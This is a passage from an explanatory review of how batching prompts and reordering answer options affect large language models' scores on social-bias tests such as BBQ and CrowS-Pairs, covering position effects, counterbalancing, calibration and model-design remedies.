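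Xie and Alanwar recommend putting one item in each prompt when the judgement is ambiguous, and caching the shared instructions. Caching lets the server reuse its work on text that begins many prompts. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the ten separate prompts in the earlier example cost the same as the combined prompt without caching, which is the price of 2,000 ordinary input tokens. This estimate leaves out the cost of storing the cached text and writing the answers, and some services cache only long instructions.

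A service that assembles its own prompts, such as one that labels a list of comments, can avoid the effects of batching by putting each item in a separate prompt. Chat users can still type several questions into one message, so a chat model has to learn to refuse one question and answer the rest.

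## Do batching and answer order change biased answers?

Giving each question its own prompt stops other questions from influencing the answer, but the order of a multiple-choice question's options can still change it. On BBQ, a test for social bias, option order matters far more than the batch. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that changing the batch altered about one answer in 200, while swapping two options altered up to 73% of one model's answers in a single BBQ category.

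### BBQ answers in served batches

Chimeraforge's rerun tested three models on 26 BBQ questions, and the score changed in 10 of 390 pairs (2.6%). All ten changes could have come from as few as two combinations of model and question, and unstable questions were overrepresented in the rerun.

In the original run, which used all 198 BBQ questions, 16 answers flipped, 7 in the unsafe direction and 9 in the safe one. The apostrophe correction did not affect these counts. Up to 8 of the 16 came from the smaller experiment that sent prompts as one list, so the main sweep had 8 to 16 BBQ flips in 2,970 pairs (0.27% to 0.54%). The first seven models of the fifteen-model study had a lower rate, with 12 flips (0.17%). None of these counts suggests that batching pushes answers towards stereotypes.

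The content of the other prompts in the batch made no visible difference either. In the local study's neighbour test, the average BBQ score was 0.769 both when the BBQ questions ran alone and when they shared a batch with adversarial prompts. Individual answers could still have changed, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

Chimeraforge also breaks the rerun's BBQ scores down by demographic category, but its 26 questions are spread over at least five categories, so the average category has about five questions or fewer. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0 on religion and 1 on nationality, while Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0 on nationality. A score of 0 could come from one question repeated at six batch sizes.

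The report calls the differences between categories highly significant (p < 0.001). Its published statistics imply a test on more than 370 rows, but there were only 78 combinations of model and question, so the test must have counted repeats as independent evidence. The weakest categories also differed between the original run and the rerun, which used the same models. These scores compare categories, not batch sizes, so they can't show that batching affects one group more than another. Banterhearts Research Lab's larger study had only 12 flips, which is also too few to compare the effect of batching across groups.

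Mozo Quesada and colleagues provide much better data, because they ran all 58,492 BBQ items. Eight of their twelve models are "decision models", which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. The other four are ordinary language models told to answer with a letter. For ten model set-ups, they reshuffled the questions, which changed the make-up of the batches, and compared 1.19 million answers. Only 0.52% changed, and repeating the test with a fixed batch size of 16 gave the same figure.

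Models varied widely around this average. Qwen3.5-0.8B changed up to 4.2% of its choices after a reshuffle, while some others changed none. When asked which parents were attentive, Qwen3.5-0.8B chose the low-income parents under one shuffle and the affluent parents under two others. However, no change in a category's bias score was significant after correction for multiple tests.

### How position bias can pass for social bias

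Suppose a test offers two answers, one of them stereotyped. A model picks the stereotyped answer 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes last. An experimenter who always lists it first will report 60% and conclude that the model is prejudiced. One who always lists it last will report 40% and conclude the opposite. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

- preference for the stereotyped answer = (p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2 = 50%
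- position effect = p₁ − p₂ = 20 percentage points

This model favours whichever answer comes first but has no net preference between the answers themselves. A model that chooses the stereotyped answer 75% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second has the same position effect, but its average of 65% shows that it also prefers the stereotyped answer.

Order can also confound research on other kinds of preference. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models given an image or a recording along with text that contradicts it. Earlier studies had often kept the two sources in a fixed order, so an apparent preference for text could partly be a preference for a position. When Li and colleagues swapped the order, putting the image or recording last consistently moved answers towards its content.

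BBQ varies the order of its options from item to item, so a position effect partly cancels out over a long test. Suppose each item is equally likely to list the stereotyped answer before or after the other group's. In 198 questions, the share that list it first will typically be about 3.6 points from half, so a position effect of 20 points would shift the measured preference by only 0.7 points. In a category with five questions, the same effect would typically shift it by 4.5 points, which is another reason to distrust category scores from small samples.

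The risk is greater when an experimenter removes the "unknown" option. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) does this with ambiguous BBQ questions, so the model has to name one of two groups. This can expose a preference that "unknown" would have hidden, but a model with no preference must also choose, and the order of the options may determine its answer.

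### Why flips must follow the content

One BBQ item contrasts a rich and a poor part of a neighbourhood, and the question is which group uses drugs. Laya, a small decision model in the study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, chose A both when A was "poor people" (probability 0.83) and when A was "rich people" (0.84), so the group it picked changed with the order of the answers.

| | A = poor, B = rich | A = rich, B = poor | Letter changed? | Answer flipped? |
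|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | A | A | no | yes |
| A model that always says "poor people" | A | B | yes | no |

Counting changes of letter would therefore make a model that always answers A look perfectly stable, and a model that keeps choosing the same option look erratic. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) avoids this by converting each letter back to the option it stood for before counting flips.

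Mozo Quesada and colleagues separated the effect of an option's position from that of its letter by leaving the option texts in place and swapping only the letters A and B. On questions about rich and poor people, this changed 7.5% of answers from Clef, a 27-billion-parameter decision model, compared with 9.5% when the options also changed position. The letters could therefore account for most of Clef's changed answers. For Laya, the figures were 8.7% and 28.8%, so position mattered more.

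The wording of labels can also change a model's answers. When the researchers replaced the letters with "poor", "rich" and "unknown", Laya chose "unknown" on 14.34% of ambiguous questions, up from 1.25%.

### Balancing three options

Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each position. BBQ's three options have six possible orders, and three of them are enough to balance position:

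1. stereotyped answer, other group, unknown
2. other group, unknown, stereotyped answer
3. unknown, stereotyped answer, other group

These three orders are still unbalanced, because the stereotyped answer comes directly before the other group's answer in two of them and directly after it in none. Using all six orders removes this imbalance too, but turns BBQ's 58,492 items into 350,952 questions.

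Mozo Quesada and colleagues used a method that takes less compute. They asked every question twice, swapping the first two options and leaving the third in place. This only partly balances the test, because the third option never moves. In about two thirds of the items, "unknown" was one of the two swapped options, so the two groups did not trade places with each other.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter design, testing knowledge questions with every correct answer in position A, then every one in B, then C, then D. The equivalent for BBQ would put the stereotyped answer in each position in turn.

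BBQ's creators also varied the order in which a story mentions its two people, but they wrote some of the variations by hand and did not always cover every combination. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapts the test to Spanish and Catalan, generates all the combinations automatically. It avoids the problem of option order by having the model score each answer separately, and recommends using every permutation when separate scoring is not possible.

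### What happens when BBQ's options swap places

The table gives results from Mozo Quesada and colleagues for eight of the twelve models. They tested one of the eight both with and without a written chain of reasoning. The second column gives the range across BBQ's eleven categories. The bias score is BBQ's own score for ambiguous questions, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Answers changed by the swap | Categories with significant bias | Highest bias score |
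|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.1–2.1% | 4 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2.5–6.4% | 9 | 19.1 |
| Clef-flash | 3.2–7.0% | 11 | 59.6 |
| Clef | 5.4–9.5% | 11 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 14.4–27.8% | 9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 18–27% | 2 | 7.7 |
| Laya | 22.2–32.9% | 8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 40.2–67.2% | 2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.3–72.6% | 9 | 29.2 |

A model can give stable answers and still be heavily biased. Clef-flash rarely changed its answer, yet had the highest bias score of all the models. Its stereotyped answers are consistent, so position bias cannot explain them.

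Jev was stable for a different reason. It answered "unknown" to 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, so few answers could switch between groups. This also keeps its bias score low, although the probabilities behind its answers still leaned towards stereotypes in all eleven categories. On a question about who speaks proper English, Jev gave "unknown" a probability of 0.64, the judge 0.36 and the line cook 0.00.

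Laya is the reverse case, with low bias scores even though nearly all its answers to ambiguous questions were wrong, because it chose "unknown" for only 3% of them. Of its answer flips, 88% went from one group to the other. If position decides which group a model names, the errors fall on both groups and the bias score stays near zero.

This also casts doubt on Mozo Quesada and colleagues' description of Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning as close to a model that names groups without bias. Swapping two options changed about half of its answers, so its stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers may have cancelled out. Without reasoning, the swap changed fewer of its answers, and its bias score on age rose from 1.5 to 7.7.

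The researchers conclude that reasoning caused the instability. But their repeat runs left out both reasoning set-ups, so nobody knows how often Qwen3.5-9B would have changed its answer with the options in the same order. Long chains of reasoning are especially sensitive to rounding, which could explain part of the 40% to 67%. Repeat runs of Qwen3.5-0.8B changed at most 4.2% of its choices, so order clearly caused most of its flips.

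The same study found an extreme version of the two-option example using CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. It asked models whether sentence 1 was the more stereotypical. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning answered yes to nearly everything, so it identified the stereotyped sentence 100% of the time when it came first and 0.5% when it came second, for an average of almost exactly 50%. Qwen3.5-0.8B answered no to nearly everything and had the opposite pattern.

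Order hardly mattered for gpt-oss-20B, which identified the stereotyped sentence 82.6% of the time when it came first and 80.7% when it came second. The task was to pick the more stereotypical sentence, which a model can do without endorsing the stereotype. The results therefore do not support Mozo Quesada and colleagues' interpretation that the model endorses stereotypes.

### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

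Option order was already a known problem for knowledge tests. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), who found that reordering the options changed accuracy by 13 to 75 points. They also cite Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), who found that rotating the options changed 37.4% of answers, though overall accuracy stayed about the same.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measure this kind of hidden change by putting thousands of nonsense words before a question and estimating how much the model's chance of answering correctly changes. Their instability measure averages the size of these changes regardless of direction, so gains and losses do not cancel out. On one set of science questions, gpt-5.4's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but its instability was 6.2%.

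This measure cannot be negative, so random variation raises it above zero even when the added words have no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated the amount due to random variation by resampling answers to the unchanged questions, then subtracted it. The study does not cover option order or social bias, but the same calculation would suit BBQ.

Paruchuri and colleagues varied order in 18 models that can read both text and images. They tried up to six orders per question and counted a flip if any answer differed. Average flip rates were 24% for reordered images, 36% for reordered answer options, and 50% for reordered mixes of text and images. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped on 13.4% of questions. None of their tests measures social bias. Their rates are not comparable with those from a single swap, because trying up to six orders gives an answer more chances to change.

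The researchers' most useful contribution for bias testing is a control that repeats the same order six times. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 3% of medical questions with several images when the order stayed the same, and on 10% when it varied. For the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 10% and 14%, so most of its changes would have happened even without reordering. They ran this control only on the two Gemini models.

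Position bias can exist even when shuffling answer options turns right answers wrong about as often as it turns wrong answers right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in a law-school admission test, which changed the results on 0.5% to 6.2% of items for leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones. The paper found this symmetry and treats it as evidence of random responding. But position bias would also produce it, because a shuffle moves the correct option into a favoured position about as often as it moves it out. The paper's finding that the models chose all five letters about equally often is better evidence against position bias.

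Answer order may matter more when a question has no clear right answer. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Llama and Mistral models were highly stable on several factual tests but much less so when the researchers reordered the options of subjective questions. The right answer to an ambiguous BBQ question is "unknown", but if a model overlooks that option, the text gives it no basis for choosing between the two groups.

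### The order of candidates and worked examples

Hiring tests face the same confound when a model compares two CVs in one prompt. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Rozado that examined gender and position together in 22 models and 70 professions. To separate the effect of a name from those of the CV and its position, an experimenter needs four versions of each comparison:

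| Version | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CV X, woman's name | CV Y, man's name |
| 2 | CV Y, man's name | CV X, woman's name |
| 3 | CV X, man's name | CV Y, woman's name |
| 4 | CV Y, woman's name | CV X, man's name |

Suppose the model chooses the woman in 70% of the versions where she comes first and 40% of those where she comes second. It favours women slightly, choosing them 55% of the time overall, but listing the woman first raises her chance of being chosen by 30 percentage points. For an individual applicant, the place in the list would matter much more than the name.

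Order can also distort a test in which one model judges another's work. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) had a model compare CVs that other models had written for women and for men. The study removed explicit mentions of gender, religion and race before judging, and checked whether the judgments stayed consistent when the CVs were reordered.

Judging candidates one at a time removes their order from the prompt. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with identical CVs under different names. The model was more likely to hire the women but recommended lower pay for them. Separate scores do not always agree with direct comparisons. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Indian candidates ranked lowest when the model compared two CVs directly, while Malay women ranked lowest when it scored each CV and drew up a shortlist. The two methods differ in more than order, so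 position bias may not explain the different rankings.

The closest evidence on the order of worked examples comes from other tasks. Paruchuri and colleagues found that order had no reliable effect on school maths problems. Order did matter in Dai and Patel's refusal tests, where later examples had more influence. Bias questions may be closer to the refusal tests because, unlike maths problems, they often lack the evidence needed to settle the answer. If the last example before a BBQ question has "unknown" as its answer, the model might become more likely to choose "unknown" too. A test would need to rotate the examples while keeping the answer options fixed, then rotate the options while keeping the examples fixed.

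### Averaging over orders

The simplest remedy is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average each option's probability. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to whichever option comes first, 0.3 to the second and 0.1 to the third. Over all six orders, every option averages 0.33, as it should for a model with no preference. Averaging does not remove real bias, so a model like Clef-flash would still give mostly stereotyped answers.

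A service that needs a decision instead of a measurement can use fewer model calls by asking each question twice and passing the case to a person if the answers disagree. Paruchuri and colleagues tested this on questions where a single attempt was right 62.9% of the time. The two answers agreed on 79.7% of questions, and accuracy on those was 64.8%. Taking the majority of three answers gave the same accuracy on all the questions, and using six answers gave 64.0%. On most of the text tests, asking twice caught between 47% and 80% of the questions whose answers changed over six orders, so many order-dependent answers would still go undetected.

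### Calibration

Calibration corrects for a model's tendency to favour certain answer letters without the need to test every answer order. An experimenter can first ask questions with blank options and measure the probability the model assigns to each letter. If it assigns 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C, dividing later probabilities by these figures removes the tendency, provided it stays the same from question to question.

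*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) develops a related method that separates a model's standing preferences from its response to the evidence in a prompt. The models still favoured some answer categories over others when the evidence was removed. The researchers then applied the method to ambiguous BBQ questions.

Calibration in a bias test should remove a model's preference for the letter A, which is an artefact. It should not remove a consistent preference for blaming one group, because BBQ measures that preference and correcting for it would make a prejudiced model look fair.

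### Changing the prompt

Prompt changes have given inconsistent results. Paruchuri and colleagues had the Gemini models rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. On a set of medical questions, this cut the flip rate from 30% to 18% for Pro but raised it from 26% to 30% for Flash. It had no effect on visual maths problems. Adding a second technique that reconciled several answers brought Pro's flip rate back up to 29%. A short note in the prompt about order made little or no difference on average.

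More reasoning does not reliably help either. A larger reasoning budget lowered Gemini Pro's flip rate from 41% to 28% on the medical questions, but made almost no difference for either model on an easier set of general questions. In the BBQ test, Qwen3.5-9B flipped less often with reasoning turned off.

### Training and model design

Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared three decision models with the Qwen models they were fine-tuned from. Nimble-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B, flipped on 13% to 25% of BBQ items, compared with 40% to 67% for the original. Most of this reduction probably comes from skipping reasoning, because the original flipped on only 18% to 27% when it didn't reason. The fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B flipped more often than its original in ten of the eleven categories.

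These developers had trained their models to answer with a single letter, which is not the same as training them to ignore answer order. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest showing a model the same question with its answers in many different orders during training, but they did not test this.

Changing how the model processes the options worked better. Von, a decision model with about 400 million parameters, processes them independently of their order, and none of its BBQ answers flipped. It still had significant bias scores in five categories, two of them against the stereotype. The protection covers only the list of options. In the CrowS-Pairs test, where the two sentences were part of the text to be judged, Von's average probability for the stereotyped sentence was 0.43 when it came first and 0.59 when it came second.
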